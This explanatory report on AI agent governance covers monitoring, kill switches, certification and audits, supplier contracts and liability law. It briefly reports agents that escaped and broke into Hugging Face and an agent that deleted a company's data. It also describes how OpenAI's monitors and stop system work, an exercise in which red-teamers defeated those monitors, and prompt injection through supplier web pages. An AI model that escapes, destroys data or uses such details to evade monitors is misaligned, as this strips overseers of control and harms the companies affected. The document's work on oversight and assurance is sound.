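OpenAI's monitoring is largely automatic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

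Pausing the agent by default after an alert is a good idea that smaller companies could copy. If a tired manager does not respond, the work is delayed, but the agent does not continue.

OpenAI can stop a model through a central system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identity number, and any job that uses agents must have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the servers that run the model check that the job's number is still valid. Cancelling the number stops the output within 35 seconds. It is not immediate because the servers store recent approvals to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse all requests. OpenAI built this control into the servers rather than the code of individual jobs because researchers constantly change that code.

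The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, however, and detection takes much longer. In the September incident, 18 minutes passed before a person started looking, while the PocketOS agent took nine seconds to delete everything. A central halt therefore cannot replace narrow permissions, but it is more useful against failures that develop over hours. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after that incident, and a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

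A company that rents a model from a developer cannot inspect the model's internal activity, but it can build a simpler way to stop the agent into its own systems. For example, its purchasing software could check before every order that the agent's login is still valid, and refuse the order if the check fails.

### What official guidance asks for

According to *Agent Risk Management*, Singapore's 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how much it can decide for itself) from its action-space (what it is allowed to do). The framework recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, because nobody can anticipate every risk. A company might first let the purchasing agent only recommend laptops, then let it place orders up to $500, and raise the limit if the results are good.

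The distinction is useful because a company can easily judge an agent by its task and overlook what else it is able to do. The PocketOS agent had a routine job, but one badly designed token gave it the power to destroy the company's data.

Regulators elsewhere have mostly relied on broader rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans no additional regulations for AI and will apply its existing ones, including those that hold senior managers accountable. In Australia, a standard that took effect in July 2025 requires financial firms to manage operational risk, including risk from their suppliers. It would cover many agent failures, although it wasn't written for them.

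By contrast, American bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 and expressly excluded generative and agentic AI, saying the technology is new and changing quickly. *Agent Risk Management* argues that the exclusion gives banks more work, because each bank now has to define its own standard for an agent, test the agent against it, and show that an informed outsider would find the approach reasonable.

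## What does a certificate or audit of an AI agent show?

A company can test an agent that runs in its own systems, but many companies rent their agents from a vendor, and no buyer can freely test the agents its suppliers use. A buyer can instead ask for a certificate or an audit report. Examiners check very different things, and a buyer who overlooks this may mistake a good report on a vendor's office procedures for evidence of how the vendor's agent behaves.

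### Four things to examine

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across a whole organisation. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the American audit firm Schellman, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as covering policies, governance structures and management processes. The auditor does not test the vendor's agent by attacking it, so a vendor could meet the standard and be certified while selling an agent that any supplier could trick.

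A SOC 2 report covers a service provider's controls over its information systems, such as who can log in and how staff approve software changes. For the more demanding Type 2 report, accountants check whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. They use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which in October opened a consultation on changing them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 leaves out risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection (hidden instructions in what the agent reads).

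AIUC-1 is meant to fill that gap. It comes from AIUC, the insurer that employs Trout, and it applies to a particular agent. An examiner can also look at the safety practices of the underlying model's developer.

| What the examiner looks at | Example | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor has rules for AI and people responsible for them | How any one agent behaves |
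| Service provider's controls | SOC 2 | The controls worked during the period | Failures specific to agents |
| One agent | AIUC-1 | This agent did well in these tests and has certain safeguards | Other agents, later versions, untested uses |
| Developer's safety practices | Internal audit or outside assessment | The developer's claims fit its internal evidence | How the model performs in the buyer's job |

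### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that is certified under the AIUC-1 standard and contributes to it, counts 51 requirements in AIUC-1 across six areas, from data privacy to preventing harm to society. Some, listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, are simple duties such as telling users when they are dealing with an AI and keeping logs of what the system did. Others involve regular testing. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an admiring newsletter profile, cites a clause requiring an independent third party to evaluate the agent's made-up answers at least every three months.

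Suppose a vendor wants a certificate for its laptop-buying agent. According to Schellman, the process usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The vendor settles which agent the assessment will cover. Vendors with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff collect policies, technical documents and test procedures, and look for gaps. Perhaps the agent keeps no record of the supplier websites it has read.
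3. AIUC's staff help the vendor close the gaps.
4. AIUC attacks the agent. A joint announcement by AIUC and Schellman (2026) mentions thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. One might be a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to order from that supplier.
5. An audit firm reviews the evidence. Sensiba (2026), another of these firms, says this includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs.
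6. AIUC issues the certificate. It then retests the agent every quarter, and the vendor has to renew after a year.

The attacks are the most valuable part. Unlike a cyber insurer's questionnaire, they can reveal whether the agent leaks data when someone tries to make it. They also partly address Power's complaint about auditors who check only paperwork.

Zeltser warns, however, that vendors can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone, and CompliancePoint's list does include a duty to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse.

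Another weak point is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the assessment includes. A vendor might certify a purchasing agent that only recommends laptops and then sell a version that also pays for them. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor covered.

### The certifier also sells the insurance

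AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for the agents that pass. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Zeltser also cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also helps vendors prepare for its tests, so its testers may be judging their colleagues' advice.

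The audit firms provide some outside scrutiny, but the vendor chooses the firm, much as Gujarat's factories chose their pollution auditors. Zeltser notes that firms compete for repeat business and that promises of a quick, easy audit have already damaged SOC 2's credibility. AIUC does check the firms. Before it fully accredited Sensiba, it observed the firm's audit of Cresta, a customer-service AI company. That is a reasonable test of competence, but Sensiba knew AIUC was watching, whereas the colleges that checked the Gujarat auditors' work came unannounced.

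AIUC's founders reply that they have a strong reason to be honest, because they would lose money on a bad agent they had certified. One of them, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated.

When AIUC insures the agents it certifies, its financial incentive to fail a risky one depends on the sums involved. Suppose AIUC earned $50,000 in fees and premiums from an agent with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected claim is only $10,000, so AIUC would expect to profit from passing the agent even if it privately doubted it. It would expect to lose money only if the chance of a claim were above 5%. The incentive is even weaker if another insurer carries most of the loss, and it disappears if the vendor buys the certificate without the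 insurance.

Insurers have combined testing and insurance before, at Underwriters Laboratories, but many insurers shared that laboratory. In Trout and colleagues' plan for the AI insurance market, advisory bodies would write standards and accredit auditors, and insurers would handle underwriting. AIUC, which led the plan, currently does all three.

ISO/IEC 42001 has more separation between roles. According to iTeh Standards' summary, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest for the bodies that certify organisations. AIUC may be moving in this direction. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC has partnered with the AICPA on a certification for AI systems and agents. The partnership would help most if the AICPA took over accrediting the auditors, since it has no claims to pay and no policies to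 sell.

### What 5,000 clean tests prove

Suppose AIUC runs 5,000 tests on the purchasing agent and it passes them all. It may still fail occasionally. An agent that fails once in 5,000 attempts on average has about a 37% chance of passing every test.

It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be before a perfect score would be surprising. If the agent fails each test with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, the usual cut-off for a surprise, gives

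*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) For 5,000 tests, *p* is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A company that places 2,000 orders a day through an agent with a perfect score could therefore get about one bad order a day. The true failure rate may be much lower, but 5,000 tests are too few to establish that.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate the tests cannot rule out | Failures in a million uses |
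|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even these figures are too optimistic if the tests are similar. If the 5,000 tests are really 50 attacks with 100 rewordings each, and the agent responds the same way to every rewording of an attack, the testers have learned about only 50 attacks. The limit is then 3/50, or 6%.

The tests also have to resemble real use, and hostile tests deliberately don't. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack and the agent fails on 0.06% of attacks. Attacks then cause less than one failure per million requests. But the tests show almost nothing about the other 999,000 requests, in which the agent might misread an honest colleague's order or choose the wrong laptop.

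A determined attacker, however, can keep trying. If an agent fails 0.06% of the time, an attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For a rare but very damaging failure, such as emailing out all the suppliers' bank details, the company should care more about that 95% than about the average failure rate.

Repairs also make test results harder to interpret. If the agent fails 20 tests and the vendor fixes those faults, passing every test on a second run of the same set mostly shows that the fixes worked. The testers need new attacks before they can use the rule of three again. A buyer should therefore ask how many kinds of attack the testers tried and how often the agent failed before any repairs, as well as how many tests it finally passed.

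### When the vendor changes the model

Four rounds of 5,000 tests without a failure would lower the upper limit on the agent's failure rate from 0.06% to 0.015%, but only if the agent stayed the same all year. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A vendor that always adopted the newest one could change models three times during a one-year certificate.

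The new model may well be better on average and still fail at something the old one handled. The old test results give some reason for optimism, but the rule of three no longer applies to them. If the vendor switches models the day after a quarterly retest, an agent that handles 2,000 orders a day may process about 180,000 in the three months before AIUC tests it again.

Vendors can also change an agent while keeping its model, for instance by giving it a tool that pays invoices. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two vendors with the same certificate may have met different requirements. Even if the vendor changes nothing, attackers will invent tricks the testers never tried.

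Zeltser recommends asking for the results of the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer could also ask the vendor to rerun the tests before switching models. The rerun would cost much less than the first certification because the test scenarios already exist.

Some of the auditor's findings should still hold after an update, because a spending limit or a narrow access token works the same way whichever model the agent uses. A buyer who expects frequent updates should probably give more weight to the auditor's findings on permissions, logs and shutdown than to the agent's test score.

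### Auditing the developer

Most vendors don't build the model inside their agent. According to Trout and colleagues, three model developers account for over 80% of deployments, so a mistake by one of them could affect many certified agents at once. Developers also use powerful models internally before release, when no buyer's certificate could cover them.

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up internal audit functions that examine three levels:

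- **The model**, including whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can really do.
- **The systems around it**, including who can reach an unreleased model, how well the developer protects the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work) and whether monitoring would catch misuse.
- **Governance**, including whether the people with authority to stop a release would hear about a problem in time.

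They expect findings about the model to give the most direct evidence of danger, but also to be the most expensive to produce and the quickest to go out of date. They expect findings about governance to last longest, because companies reorganise their committees less often than they update their models. They therefore want auditors to look beyond the model, which most outside testing has focused on. They found little evidence that assurance at developers yet covers company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

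The auditors would need access to secrets that competitors and hostile governments would like to steal. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the developer's staff who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. Some specialists might read sensitive material in a secure room without being able to copy it. This proposal seems workable but has not been tested. It also does little for outsiders, since the developer's board may keep the findings to itself.

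Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote audits by outsiders. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) want these auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to check developers' claims and practices. They propose four levels of assurance, from the limited testing that developers already commission to scrutiny strong enough to support an international treaty. Labelling the level would help distinguish a few days of testing from a months-long investigation, since developers can currently call both an "independent evaluation".

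### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has come closer than most to such an audit. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to check each model before the next one arrives. METR's access included test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to its own list, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

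METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

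The figure of two mattered because Anthropic had set it as a threshold. By the time AI helped it make two years' progress in one, it planned to have taken specific steps to protect its models from theft and to monitor its own AI development. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

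METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration of AI development, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports. Readers of the public report could not have discovered these doubts, because they were in a document that only insiders and METR could read.

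It was also METR's second critical review that year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. One complaint was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the overall danger.

The public has to take much of METR's November assessment on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

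Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

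That is a fair reason to hide a training method from competitors, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a method or the company's reputation. A second reviewer with the full version, perhaps a regulator, could check this without publishing anything. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary.

METR seems fairly independent. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It also criticised Anthropic twice in six months, which is better evidence of its independence than its funding. But Anthropic invited METR in, withheld a few items as too sensitive to share, and could decline to repeat the exercise.

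Outsiders can also attack a developer's controls instead of reviewing its claims. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Their attack was a harder test than OpenAI's replay of its July incident.

This can help a company decide whether to believe what a developer says about the model inside its purchasing agent, but it would not show whether the agent will order the right laptops.

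### New York City's audit law

Governments could require developers and deployers to accept audits. New York City tried this with software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

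The auditor mainly calculates "impact ratios". If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. The law requires the auditor to calculate these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but sets no minimum. An employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply or has ignored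 it.

The city's enforcement did not resolve this uncertainty. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Few complaints were to be expected, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. When the department reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

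These figures suggest that a legal duty to be audited achieves little when the audited company decides whether the duty applies and nobody competent checks that decision. They are weak evidence on whether bias audits make hiring fairer, because so few employers visibly had one. A law requiring audits of AI agents would be even harder to enforce through complaints, because people and companies may not know that they dealt with an agent, let alone which model it used or whether anyone had tested that version.

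## How do contracts and the law carry responsibility between organisations?

A company that finds a problem in a supplier's audit report still has to get the supplier to fix it. It has no authority over the supplier's staff or software, so it relies on a contract that a court will enforce. A contract generally binds only the organisations that signed it, so anyone else an agent harms has to rely on the general law.

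### Controlling a supplier from outside

Suppose the company rents its purchasing agent from a vendor for $60,000 a year. The vendor runs the agent on another company's model and keeps the data with a cloud host.

A buyer usually has the most bargaining power before it signs, because a vendor that refuses a request may lose the sale. The buyer can check the vendor's finances, insurance and security record, ask who the vendor's own suppliers are, and test the agent with deliberately faulty orders.

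The contract then creates continuing duties. The vendor might have to report a security incident within two days, give notice before it changes the model, hand over its logs after a failure, and let the buyer leave with its data. It might also give an indemnity, a promise to pay for specified losses, typically from claims by outsiders. If the agent leaked a supplier's confidential prices and the supplier sued the buyer, the vendor would pay.

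Most vendors cap their liability, often at one year's fees. If a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent whose error costs it $400,000, a vendor with such a cap owes at most $60,000 and the company bears the other $340,000. The cap may also apply to any indemnity, and many contracts exclude lost profits.

A liability cap weakens the vendor's incentive to take care, as does having too little money to pay claims. Suppose the vendor has 100 customers like this one, and a safeguard would cut each customer's yearly chance of a $400,000 loss from 5% to 2%. The safeguard would prevent $1.2 million of expected losses a year but reduce the vendor's expected liability by only $180,000. If it costs $500,000, the vendor would need some other benefit to justify it, such as keeping customers who would leave after a failure. Without a cap, though, a vendor facing unlimited claims over a $60,000 contract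 would raise its price or refuse to sell.

### What the supplier's auditor leaves out

The contract may also give the buyer a right to audit the vendor. Few buyers use it, since audits are expensive and a vendor with thousands of customers can't host thousands of inspections. The vendor usually offers its own auditor's report instead, commonly a SOC 2 report, which can leave the buyer unprotected even if the auditor is honest and competent.

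One reason is that the auditor may leave out the vendor's own suppliers, which accountants call the carve-out method. The report on the purchasing agent's vendor might name the cloud host and the model developer and list the controls they are supposed to have, but the auditor would not have tested whether they have them. The buyer would need separate reports on both. This is a large omission for an AI agent, because a change by the model developer can alter everything the agent does.

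The auditor may also assume that the customer has certain controls in place, such as setting a spending limit and cancelling the logins of employees who leave. The report lists these as "complementary user entity controls". If the customer never set a limit, the agent can spend without restriction even when all the vendor's controls work as described. Somebody at the customer has to compare the list with what the customer actually does, which is dull work and easy to skip when the auditor's opinion on the first page is favourable.

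Reports also go out of date. If the auditor examined the period up to June and the buyer signs in November, the vendor may fill the gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from its managers that nothing important has changed.

### DORA, the EU's rules for banks' suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses most of these gaps for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its basic principle is that a bank remains fully responsible for its legal duties even when a technology supplier does the work.

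Before signing, the bank must investigate the supplier and consider whether the bank is becoming too dependent on one company. It must keep a register of all its technology contracts for its supervisors. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give both the bank and its supervisors unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The bank also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. It must assess the risks from subcontractors, and the contract must specify whether the supplier may use them and on what conditions.

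DORA's detailed rules sensibly allow a bank to use its supplier's certificates and audit reports only if it checks that they cover the right systems and doesn't rely on them alone over time. The rules also let several banks audit one supplier together, which spreads the cost and spares the supplier repeated visits.

Contracts give banks little power over a supplier they all need, so DORA lets European supervisors oversee the most critical providers directly. The first list of these providers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that obstructs them risks daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. They can't fine a provider for rejecting a recommendation, although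 national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

DORA gives a small bank rights that it could probably never negotiate with a large cloud provider. A laptop buyer outside the financial sector has no such law and may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. It is too early to say whether DORA has reduced failures. A bank could fill in its register and write an exit plan that nobody ever tests, which is the kind of paperwork Michael Power warned about.

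DORA also deals only with suppliers. When a customer's AI agent logs in to a bank, the bank may have no contract with whoever built or runs that agent.

### Who can claim when an agent causes a loss?

The answer depends heavily on the claimant's relationship with the organisation that used the agent.

| Claimant | Example | Main protection | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | A passenger who trusts an airline's chatbot | Consumer law, and the company's responsibility for what it tells customers | The claim may be too small to pursue, or the customer's own agent made the mistake |
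| Contracting business | The company that rents a purchasing agent | The contract, including its indemnities and audit rights | Liability caps, or a vendor that cannot pay |
| Stranger | A job applicant whom a vendor's software screens out | Negligence, discrimination and product liability law | Proving what happened and who is responsible |

A Canadian case from 2024 is the best-known example of a customer's claim. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

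Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

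The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on its fare rules without supplying the relevant part. Still, the reasoning seems likely to spread, because otherwise a company could escape its own promises by having software make them. The case concerned a few hundred dollars, but Trout and colleagues describe a progression from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025.

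### Does an agent's deal bind its principal?

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 500 laptops when the company wanted 50. If a human clerk had exceeded a private limit in this way, the supplier could often enforce the order as long as the company had made the clerk appear to have authority. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law on human representatives doesn't apply directly, but courts can reach much the same result by treating the software as the company's tool.

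American law already does part of this. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999, which allows two parties' software to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the deal. The company would therefore probably have to pay for 500 laptops unless another rule, such as the law on mistakes, excused it.

In many legal systems, a party to a contract cannot enforce a price that it knew the other side had agreed to by mistake. When software trades on both sides, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades. The majority held that it had no right to do so, and assessed knowledge of the mistake by what the programmer of the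 seller's software had known. The programmer had set the extreme price as a precaution, without knowing that buyers would trade at it by mistake, so the trades were valid.

This approach worked because the programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. It would be much harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer would have chosen the price. If the supplier's agent noticed that 500 looked like a typing error and accepted the order anyway, a court would have to decide whether the supplier "knew". The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on a maximum order size or a period in which either side can cancel.

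Large organisations can also use their own terms to set who is responsible for an agent's actions. Several American banks did so in October 2026, after Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can act online for its user. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab block outside agents from acting inside accounts, while Wells Fargo allows them at the customer's own risk. Wells Fargo's terms and JPMorgan's new ones both treat anything an agent does as the customer's own instruction. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that "There's a liability transfer" (More, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*). According to *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026), the retailer Target also treats purchases by a customer's agent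 as authorised.

The banks have a reasonable complaint about security, because an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer, has the same permissions and leaves no separate record. The banks also have a financial motive, since agents could automatically move idle savings to accounts that pay more interest. The National Law Review article cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

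The new terms may not settle who pays. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* points out that existing consumer protections could still apply. American law limits what consumers owe for unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank cannot remove that protection by contract. But if a customer gives someone their password, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. It isn't clear how a court would apply this rule to an agent that had permission to pay bills and bought shares instead. Business customers usually have fewer statutory protections, so they should read such terms more carefully than consumers need to.

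### Mobley v. Workday and the stranger's problem

Someone who isn't party to a contract has no terms to consult. Derek Mobley, an African American over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used software from the company Workday, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m., which made him suspect that no person had read the application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

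Workday replied that it only sells software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. A legal agent is a person or company that acts for another, and American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The remaining claims are mostly that the software produces worse results for some groups, whether or not anyone intended it to.

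The plaintiffs won another preliminary ruling in June 2026. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law could not protect applicants outside California who sought jobs outside the state. The judge let those claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the screening itself came from Workday's Californian operations, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If that reasoning survives, the law that protects people could depend on the software vendor's home state, even if they live far away from it.

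The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. In their motion, the plaintiffs argue that Workday uses the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that design discriminates. Workday opposed the motion in two filings on 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

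Workday also wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. Members must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. The judge plans a hearing on the proposed class action in March, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

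Most applicants won't sue if they have to do so separately, because each would need to find out which employer used which Workday feature and then pay for a lawyer and a statistician. Workday may still be right that its customers' settings differ too much for one trial. The employer and the vendor can also blame each other. A contract between them may divide the costs, but it can't take away the applicant's claim.

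People who have no contract with a company can still sue it for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Following common practice is not always a defence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugboats had none, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. By the same reasoning, a company could be negligent for giving its agent far more access than the job needs, even if its competitors do the same. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary safety standards can acquire legal force, because a court may use them as evidence of what was reasonable.

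Negligence law is much less helpful when the harm is purely financial. Many legal systems restrict such claims by strangers, partly because one mistake can cause losses for an almost unlimited number of people. A company that loses sales because someone else's agent disabled its supplier might therefore recover nothing.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU is about to make some of these claims easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault.

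The directive expressly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Whoever develops an AI system is a manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. The maker of a defective component can be liable too.

Suppose a retailer sells a household agent under its own brand, built on a developer's model, and a defect makes the agent turn on an empty oven and burn the kitchen. The owner could claim the full loss from the retailer or, if the model counts as a defective component, from the developer. The two companies can then argue over who bears the cost, but no contract can limit what they owe the owner.

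The rules on evidence matter as much for AI, because few homeowners could explain why a model did something. Once the owner has a plausible claim, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If they don't, or if the product lacks the logging that the law requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the fire, is likely. The companies can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

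Manufacturers also remain responsible for software updates they control, so they can't escape liability by saying that an agent was safe when they sold it. A large enough update counts as a new product, so an agent sold in November 2026 could later come under the new rules. Manufacturers are also no less liable when a hacker exploits the defect.

The limits on what people can claim for are severe, however. Even if the agent is plainly defective, the directive covers only some kinds of damage:

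| What the defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Burns a homeowner's kitchen | Yes |
| Deletes family photographs that had no backup | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the claimant is a business and the data is professional |
| Buys a consumer the wrong €1,500 laptop | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Screens out a job applicant because of age | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

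So the directive protects customers and strangers who suffer physical harm or lose personal data, but does almost nothing for contracting businesses. It would not help Mobley or someone whose agent empties a bank account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the bank account case with JPMorgan's terms.

Companies can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. An AI company might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. Under the directive's preamble, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the defence with the preamble.

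Each EU country also has to pass its own law to carry out the directive. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain may eventually follow the EU. In October, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, but it doesn't expect to finish its report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

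### What the AI Act requires

The directive provides for compensation after harm, whereas the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm by imposing duties on developers and deployers. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of these duties. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Who has the duty | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
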